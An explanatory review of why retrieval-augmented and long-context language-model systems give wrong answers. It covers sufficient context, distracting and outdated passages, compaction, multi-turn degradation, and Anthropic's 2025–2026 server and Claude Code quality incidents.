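A model may answer wrongly because it misused good passages or because the passages were inadequate. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

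This test doesn't require the correct answer, so software can run it while a system is in use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. On one set of multi-step questions, it classified more than half of the contexts as insufficient, even though the passages came with the dataset.

Models from 2024 often gave wrong answers even when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the passages did not, the models should have said they did not know, but retrieval made them less likely to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since the passages answered many of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the passages lacked the necessary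 information.

A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They could supply the missing facts themselves, guess between two options or combine a partial clue with what they had already learned. Joren and colleagues used both the sufficiency of the context and the model's confidence in its answer to decide when the system should decline. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered, with a largest gain of 2% to 10% depending on the model. Newer models may behave differently, but the distinction between sufficient and insufficient context still applies to them.

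Longer reasoning reduced the effect of made-up words, but it may not help a model that already has a good passage. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) tested five Gemma and MedGemma models on questions about medical abstracts. Forcing MedGemma 27B to reason for longer raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 80.1% when it had no abstract. But when models received the correct abstract, reasoning beyond roughly 128 to 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The researchers forced the reasoning by repeatedly telling the model to continue reflecting, which may have encouraged it to doubt a correct answer. Models that decide for themselves when to stop might not lose as much accuracy.

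### Distracting passages

Passages that resemble the question without answering it often lower accuracy more than unrelated ones do. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models questions with a random document, a random chat or a "hard" distractor that a language model had written to fit the question. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several news articles, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a hard distractor. On Musique, another multi-step benchmark, the scores were 87.3, 85.0 and 37.4.

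The effect varied widely among models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost only 4.6 points with hard distractors on MultihopRAG. Unusually, DeepSeek-R1 lost far more with random documents (29 points) than with hard distractors (6.7). A distractor written for a particular question is also a harsher test than most searches would produce, so a fall of 51 points is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for the hospital.

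Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used more natural distractors. They filled a 128,000-token context with one passage containing the answer and other text that did not. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had returned for the question, after a model had removed any that gave the answer. The remaining space held random passages or a repeated filler sentence. As the share of hard distractors rose from 0 to 100%, much of the loss in accuracy occurred between 0 and 10%. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, that range accounted for 58% of the total loss.

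Gao and colleagues explain this by the way models divide their attention. Let p be the share of hard distractors, and suppose each of their tokens attracts r times as much attention as a filler token. Hard distractors then take up

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

of the attention that goes to distractors. In Llama-3.1-8B, r averaged about 340 in the parts of the model that look up information. At p = 0.1 the formula gives 34 / 34.9, or 97%. The hard distractors already dominate, so adding more of them makes relatively little difference.

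The same calculation implies that a filter must remove nearly all hard distractors to help much. Gao and colleagues started with a context in which 80% of the distractors were hard and gradually removed the hard ones. As the context shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose no faster than when they removed random passages from a context with the opposite mix. Most of the gain came from shortening the text. Filtering hard distractors had a clear advantage only when almost none remained. The experiment used only two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and contexts far longer than a few leaflets. For the 16 or 32 passages in a typical medical system, Kim and colleagues found that even an imperfect filter was worthwhile.

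### Outdated and conflicting passages

A passage can be relevant, clearly written and sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and still be wrong. This happens when a hospital replaces a leaflet but leaves the old version in the search index. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, 87 of them in medicine. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without retrieval, then gave it a document supporting the old answer. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

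The wording of the prompt also mattered. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Many systems include such an instruction for good reason. A hospital that has just changed its advice, for example, needs the model to follow the new document. When the document was up to date, four open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. A general warning to distrust documents could therefore make a model keep an outdated answer when the document is correct.

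Adding dates was not enough to fix the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question from one when the document was still valid to one when it no longer applied. The models mostly failed to adjust. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table. These large models could apply a stated rule about validity but rarely worked it out from the dates alone.

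The software can also deal with outdated text before the model receives it. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. Removing outdated text worked better in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which tested questions about changing software. When forced to answer, an ordinary RAG system gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with at most 3% for a system that deleted old values from its store. Deletion requires knowing which text replaces which, and that is easier for a version number than for a paragraph of medical advice.

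Sometimes two current sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier research in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of unambiguous general-knowledge questions. In medicine, *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions with fixed sets of research abstracts. The leading models passed 85% to 95% of the questions when the abstracts were consistent. When the abstracts truly conflicted, the models reached the experts' main conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. Stronger models tended to choose conclusions that some of the evidence supported but that the experts had ranked lower, so not all of these disagreements were plain mistakes. For such questions, a small change in k could decide which side the model receives. An answer that reports the disagreement would depend less on k.

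### Finding the step that failed

If the hospital's assistant tells the visitor to wait a week, an engineer can check each step from the leaflet to the model in order. The engineer first checks that the current leaflet contains the right advice, that the index holds that version, and that splitting kept the sentence and its condition together. The next checks are that the search returned that chunk, that reranking kept it, and that the model received it along with the whole question. If every check passes, the model misused good evidence. Otherwise, the engineer can start repairs at the first step that failed, though a later step may be faulty too.

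| Step | Sign of failure | What the system must log |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The right text is missing, outdated or split from its condition | Document versions and validity dates, chunk boundaries, discarded chunks |
| Search | The index holds the right chunk, but the search does not return it | The exact search query, k, the embedding model, the ranked results with scores |
| Reranking | The search returns the chunk, but the reranker drops it | The order before and after, with scores |
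| Packing | The chunk or part of the question is missing from the final input | The complete final input and its length, counted with the answering model's tokenizer |
| Generation | The input contains the right evidence and the answer is still wrong | Model version, settings, the unedited answer and its citations |

Simple automatic checks can attribute a failure to the wrong step. Muthyam counted a packing failure whenever the packed text lacked the answer, even if the search had already failed. With five passages, 16.6% of questions had no passage from the right paragraph and 20.4% had no answer in the packed text, so the steps after the search probably lost the answer for only about 4% of questions. Word matching can also find an answer by accident. In one run with random replacements, the answer's words appeared in 60.8% of packed texts, although only 59.2% of searches had found the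 right paragraph. Citations aren't reliable evidence either, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

Reruns give better evidence about the cause. The engineer can put the right passage into the logged input by hand and run it again. If the answer becomes correct, the fault occurred before generation. Running the question with no passages shows whether retrieval made the answer worse, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. Each version needs many runs, as with any change of prompt.

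The log must keep the input as the model received it, after any cut. An engineer who later rebuilds the input from the stored passages and question will get the complete text, even if the model never received the end of it. In Muthyam's experiment, inputs logged this way would show directly how many questions the software had cut off.

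## How input length and long sessions change performance

Few current models have a limit as low as the 512 tokens in Muthyam's system, but all have a limit that a long conversation can reach. The visitor who asked about the swollen calf might go on to describe the father's medical history, medicines and test results over dozens of messages. Once the conversation exceeds the context window, the hospital's software must refuse the next message or leave something out. Answers can also get worse long before the window is full. A larger window lets the software keep more text, but it does not prevent this decline.

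### When the text does not fit

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company running a model can set a lower input limit than the model's context window. The paper lists windows ranging from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the experiments for *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the service running Google's Gemma rejected most inputs of about 20,000 tokens as too long. The failure rate for calls to Claude also rose with input length, from about 12% at 9,000 tokens to 60% at 35,000, though both lengths are far below Claude's window. The accuracy results from these experiments exclude failed calls.

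A rejected message produces an error, but users may not notice truncation, in which the software cuts the text until it fits. Suppose the visitor's first message mentioned that the father had recently had surgery, which raises the risk of a blood clot. If the software drops the oldest turns, the model will give advice without accounting for the surgery, and that advice may be just as well written. Cutting from the end can instead remove the question, as probably happened in Muthyam's system.

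Compaction replaces old turns with a summary, which the model itself usually writes. Belcak and colleagues describe a typical procedure in which the software sets a threshold below the context limit, for example 36,000 tokens out of 48,000. When the conversation passes the threshold, the software prompts the model to summarise the information still needed for the task. It then starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary, and repeats the process whenever the new conversation gets too long.

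A summary can drop a detail that seems unimportant, such as the date of surgery. It can also turn "the doctor thought it might be a clot" into "he had a clot". Later summaries build on earlier ones, so errors persist and more details disappear. Belcak and colleagues give an example in which some loss is unavoidable. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) observes a series of coin tosses and may later have to report any one of them. Each toss is one bit of information, so a summary with room for 1,000 bits cannot record every possible series of 1,001 tosses. Software can avoid this by storing the full conversation elsewhere and letting the model search it, but the model then has to detect when something is missing.

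Compaction can reduce strong models' accuracy very little. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, such as repairing software and serving simulated customers. They lowered the limit in stages, to 16,000 tokens on four benchmarks and even further on the other two. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the software compacted the conversation after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75 of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 78 with the full history, and Opus 4.5 solved slightly more than before.

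In many of these tasks, however, the agent can recover details that the summary left out. When a programming agent edits a file, the file stays on the computer after the software discards the conversation, so the agent can read it again. The visitor's remark about surgery exists only in the conversation. The benchmarks with simulated users are closer to the hospital's case, and their losses stayed within the same range.

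### The position of the evidence

Early research on performance decline within the context window focused on where the relevant information was. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than near the beginning or end, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

The effect persists, but it depends on the task. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same U shape for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions whose answer depends on one sentence in a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. By contrast, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) placed a sentence at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy between them, though accuracy fell as the input grew.

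### The same question in a longer text

Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, but it has published its code, which lets others check the results. In its main experiment, Chroma hid one sentence, such as a classmate's advice to write every week, in a collection of essays and asked models what the advice was. It kept the question and the sentence the same while increasing the surrounding text over eight lengths.

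All 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse as the text got longer. They declined faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it. Adding a single misleading sentence, such as one giving a professor's advice instead of the classmate's, also lowered accuracy. Unexpectedly, the models did better when Chroma shuffled the essays' sentences into random order, which Chroma cannot explain. Chroma charts the decline for each model but gives no overall figure, so the study is better evidence that performance falls than of how much it falls.

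In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a user's earlier chats. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they more often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. The long version also required the models to find the relevant passages, so this test does not isolate the effect of length.

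In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether longer input lowers accuracy even when a model can find the evidence it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put irrelevant text between them. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and question word for word to check that it could find them. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short version.

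The researchers then made the added text less distracting by replacing the essays with blank spaces and, for the two open models, by blocking the model from attending to the added tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 added tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, blocked tokens | Mistral-7B, blocked tokens | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
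| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

Du and colleagues report declines of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments, but that range does not describe GPT-4o or Gemini. The table omits Claude because its published results are unreliable. Two of the four rows for Claude are identical, and the paper calls the model version 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another.

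Blocked tokens still take up positions, so the question remains 30,000 positions away from the evidence. Du and colleagues link the decline to a bias that models acquire in training about where text appears. But accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the spaces came before the evidence and the question directly followed the evidence, so distance is not the whole cause.

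A simple remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays added to the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no added text, so shortening the input probably accounts for most but not all of the gain.

### Long inputs and the models of 2026

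Newer models are much better at finding facts in long inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other commercial models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall tests, but did much worse when the answer did not appear in the text and they had to work it out from the whole input.

Some of these tasks required the models to keep track of changes, such as the positions of balls under cups through a long series of swaps. On three such tasks, the commercial models often did no better than a simple guess. But longer inputs contained more swaps, so the tasks got harder as well as longer. The models also had to work without writing code, though code would have made the swaps easy to follow.

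In other tasks, the models had to learn a pattern from examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. These tasks are better evidence of how length affects performance, because a longer input supplies more examples and should make the task easier. Scores sometimes rose at first but fell again as the inputs grew longer. Across the whole benchmark, Yen and colleagues found that some models' performance dropped by as much as 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

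Anthropic's results also show a decline with the longest inputs. According to Agentpedia, the company's June 2026 system card gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 out of 100 on a test of following links through a network at 256,000 tokens, and 79.4 at one million. Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Here too, as Chroma points out, a longer input means a larger network to search, so the drops of 12 to 18 points are not due to length alone.

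Task difficulty can greatly affect performance even when input length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic versions, but scores fell sharply on harder ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that can find a single sentence in a long patient record will also use the record well. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

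Belcak and colleagues found that models often do better if they read a long document in parts. They stored the input as files for the models to search, instead of putting all of it into the context. On seven benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and changed by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5. Some inputs were larger than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so part of its gain probably came from avoiding that limit. Search tools may also have helped directly, since a program can count marked numbers in a text without error.

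### Agents that stop searching too early

As an agent searches, its context fills with its queries, the results and its reasoning about what to try next. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models answering difficult questions by searching, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Long before the window was full, the agents often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended in one of these two ways.

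Hard questions lead to long searches, so a high failure rate in long searches doesn't show that length is the cause. Xia and colleagues therefore ran each question five times. Even on questions that a model usually answered correctly, many of its unsuccessful attempts ended in giving up or an uncertain answer. The researchers also used a model to mark each step where the agent made no progress. Agents usually stopped early more often when more of their steps had been fruitless, even among searches of similar length. They also usually stopped early more often in longer searches, even when the share of fruitless steps was similar. Both the length and the content of the history may therefore matter, though neither comparison proves a cause.

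Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching reduced the rate of these failures on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Replacing the history with a summary whenever it reached a set length reduced the rate to 1.4%, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Part of the gain came from doing more work, as the average number of tool calls rose from 27.7 to 62.8. With summaries, 41.6% of attempts ended with no answer, mostly because the agent had used up its 100 turns.

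No single method worked best for every model. Giving parts of the search to separate sub-agents, which returned only their conclusions, raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy over three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%. GLM-4.7 scored 57.5% with sub-agents and 60.4% with summaries.

### Whether length or the number of steps is to blame

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that the number of steps causes the decline in performance over long sessions, and that shortening the context makes it worse. If every step must be correct and each succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r<sup>H</sup>. With r = 0.95, an eight-step task succeeds 66% of the time and a 32-step task 19%, however short the context is.

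To separate the two causes, Mittal gave nine models the same series of operations, such as updates to account balances, in three ways: one operation per message with the full history, one per message with a shortened history and a running record of the state, or all the operations in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history (a logit slope of −0.44) and by about 0.50 with the shortened history (−0.69). If a model had a 90% chance of success with two operations in both cases, its chance with 32 would be about 61% with the full history and 36% with the shortened one. When all the operations came in one message, each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.67 (−0.40), which was not statistically distinguishable from the result with the full history.

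The result is a reason not to discard history carelessly, but it does not show that length is harmless. Shortening the history also removed information the model had produced along the way, as Mittal acknowledges. A shorter context may well help if it keeps everything the task needs. The single-message version does not settle whether length hurts performance either, because it never varied length while keeping the number of operations the same.

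The results also call for caution because the models are old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and at least one test seems small. In that test, models used tools to follow a hidden chain of links, and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with two or four links but only 27% of the time with 16. All the test's success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts for each combination of model and length.

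Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also inconsistent with the formula. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61<sup>8</sup> is only about 0.02. Reaching 42% would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step, which would still leave almost no chance of success at 100 steps, where Mittal projects 24%. Averaging separate projections for different models could produce success rates that fall this slowly. For example, two models with per-step reliabilities of 1 and 0.22 average 0.61, but their average success after eight steps is 50%. The paper does not describe the calculation that way, so the projections are not usable as they stand.

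The conflict with Xia and colleagues may arise partly because the tasks involve different kinds of steps. When a model edits a text 32 times in a row, one wrong edit spoils the result. A fruitless web search only wastes time, and another search may find the answer. That would explain how GLM-4.7 made more than twice as many tool calls after compaction and still became more accurate. The quality of the summary also matters, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little accuracy when they wrote their own summaries.

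Other evidence supports each side. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave seven open models prompts averaging about 65,000 tokens that required nearly as much text in reply, with reasoning turned off. The best model got every required item right in 17.1% of documents, and four models never did. A small error rate is enough to cause this. A model that got each item right 99.9% of the time would complete only 37% of 1,000-item documents without an error. On the other side, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes web tasks on which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated themselves, although the necessary information was still in the context window.

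### An experiment to separate the causes

Comparing long and short runs after the fact cannot show whether length itself changes performance. On short inputs in *AbductionBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1% when it reasoned in eight. *AbductionBench* describes this relation as associational because the harder cases may have needed more steps. An experimenter has to set the number of steps and the length independently.

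Account balances would suit such an experiment, since a program can calculate the correct balance after every operation. In each of the table's four comparisons, the experimenter changes one thing and asks for the same kind of balance at the end.

| Change | Kept the same | What a lower score would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text between operations, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens in total | Number of operations; all information | An effect of the longer context |
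| Increase the operations from 8 to 32, with less neutral text | Total length, at 64,000 tokens | An effect of the number of steps |
| Replace a list of every balance the model had reached with the model's own summary | Number of operations; length | Information lost or distorted in the summary |
| Replace a list of the correct balances with the balances the model had reached | Number of operations; length | Earlier mistakes carried forward |

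Each version would need many runs. The neutral text could affect results through its content as well as its length, as the made-up words did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. With an open model, researchers could also block attention to the neutral text, as Du and colleagues did, to separate the effects of distraction and distance. Mittal's shortened history combines several of these changes, so its steeper slope cannot be attributed to any one of them.

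### Instructions spread over several messages

Even a short conversation can cause errors when the user gives information in pieces. A user may first ask only whether a swollen leg is serious, then add that the patient is their 71-year-old father, and mention his surgery last. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) compared this with putting everything in one message. The study divided 600 complete instructions into pieces. One arithmetic problem became a question about when a boy will be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages on how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how many melt. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

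The 15 models performed 39% worse on average when the information came in pieces over several messages, across six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising documents. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause. Length cannot explain most of the decline either, because only the summarising task had long inputs. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped even when the researchers split the instruction into only two pieces.

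Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution after the user had supplied the missing facts. The models also gave too little weight to the middle turns of the conversation. A provisional answer is reasonable when information is missing, but the model should revise it when new facts arrive. The models failed to do this even though the experiment allowed several attempts and ended the conversation as soon as one was correct.

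Repeating the user's information raised GPT-4o's score, but not to the 93.0 it reached with the original single instruction. It scored 59.1 with the information in pieces, 65.3 when every turn restated everything so far, and 76.6 when only a final message restated all of it. Restating at every turn helped less, perhaps because the model's earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. The final restatement is hard to use in practice because software can't predict which of the user's messages will be the last.

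"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributes most of the decline to unreliability rather than a loss of ability. The paper reports ten runs of each instruction. It defines aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, but this split depends partly on how the two are measured. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 0 or 100. If a model's successes fall from ten out of ten to two out of ten, the 90th percentile is still 100, so measured aptitude does not change. The fall in average performance is easier to interpret.

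Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the instruction came in one message. When the instruction was split across several messages, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero. A small difference in an early reply can grow as the conversation continues.

Newer models have improved only somewhat. Laban's team repeated its own tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the average decline had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. This was not an independent replication, but Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code for others to repeat the tests.

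Researchers disagree about how to describe the fault. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants. Training results support the claim about ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models on instructions given in pieces, using each model's own answers to the complete instructions rather than a stronger model's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Whether the method works as well on the largest models is still unknown.

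## How product and server changes degraded Claude in 2025 and 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which inputs or settings to change, but users of a commercial product usually don't know what has changed. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic changed its servers or products in ways that made Claude's answers worse, although the models stayed the same. Both times, users complained for weeks while the company's own test results looked normal.

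### Short requests on long-context servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending some short requests to these servers on August 5, and the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and had extended it to all its own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16. Amazon's Bedrock service was still receiving the fix when the report came out.

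Only the server's configuration differed for the misrouted requests. They contained the same text as before, and a larger context window would not have cut any of it off. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long inputs handled short ones badly. One possible reason is that some methods of extending a window change how a model represents the position of every token, even in a short text.

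Some users were affected much more than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers and every user sent ten, routing each request independently would give about 83% of users at least one affected answer, but only about 1% would get five or more. If all of a user's requests went to the same server, 84% of users would get no affected answers and the other 16% would get ten each. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The harm also varied by platform. The share of affected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

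In the same weeks, two other faults, unrelated to context, affected which tokens Claude produced. A wrong setting introduced on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed that change on September 2. The second fault was in a compiler, and new code for choosing tokens exposed it. It could remove the most probable token from consideration. This fault occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

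Users learned about these problems piecemeal. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded an early notice that some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours from August 25. That matches the period when the wrong TPU setting affected Opus 4.1. By then, the routing error had been active for three weeks.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The second incident involved Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its quality to three changes. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and a related product called Cowork. Developers who sent requests directly through the API were unaffected.

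| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | An interface setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The context |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The prompt |

**Default effort.** When Anthropic added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster responses on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium.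 On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

Users may not understand a change even when a dialog box tells them about it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the medium default on the forum Hacker News, under the name bcherny. One user replied that they had not known about the default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

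**Deleted reasoning.** Anthropic caches a session's processed text so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again for every new message. It clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session is slow and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic's engineers tried to reduce the delay and usage by deleting Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

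Because of a programming error, the software repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. Suppose a user leaves after turn 20 and comes back for another 20 turns, with one block of reasoning per turn. By turn 40, Claude should have had at least the 20 most recent blocks, but it had only one. It could still see which files it had edited, but not why. Unlike compaction, the deletion left no summary. Users reported that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

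Resumed sessions are normal for some people, though Anthropic describes them as a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions left open for an hour or more, even after closing dozens of others, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

**Length limits.** Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. This was risky because, according to Anthropic, the extra text also makes the model better at hard problems. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both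 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

The 3% figure is imprecise because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. The drop may also be partly chance because it was the largest in a set of evaluations, although finding the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic adds that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same limits might have a different effect in another product.

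### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but did not publish its findings until April 23. In both incidents, it found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some users are always dissatisfied, and sampling variation makes any model fail now and then.

The faults also affected different people at different times. From March 26 to April 7, 2026, one user might have had both medium effort and missing reasoning, while another who had selected high effort and never paused for an hour had neither. In late August 2025, all three of that year's faults were active at once, on different models and hardware. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

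A server fault that affects few requests barely changes the average success rate. Suppose Claude completes 70% of tasks and a fault halves that rate for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.28 percentage points. A test with 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it would almost certainly miss the fault, even if it ran on the same servers as customers' requests. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall by 5.6 points, which the test would probably detect, but the routing error reached that level only in its worst hour.

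Although the length limits affected every session that used the new prompt, a small effect was still hard to detect. To distinguish a three-point drop from chance at a success rate near 70%, a tester would need about 1,900 independent attempts with each version of the prompt, which would make the drop twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but the tasks still have to be ones that the new line makes harder.

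Anthropic's evaluations were also too narrow. In 2025, they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token, and can still complete the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the decline.

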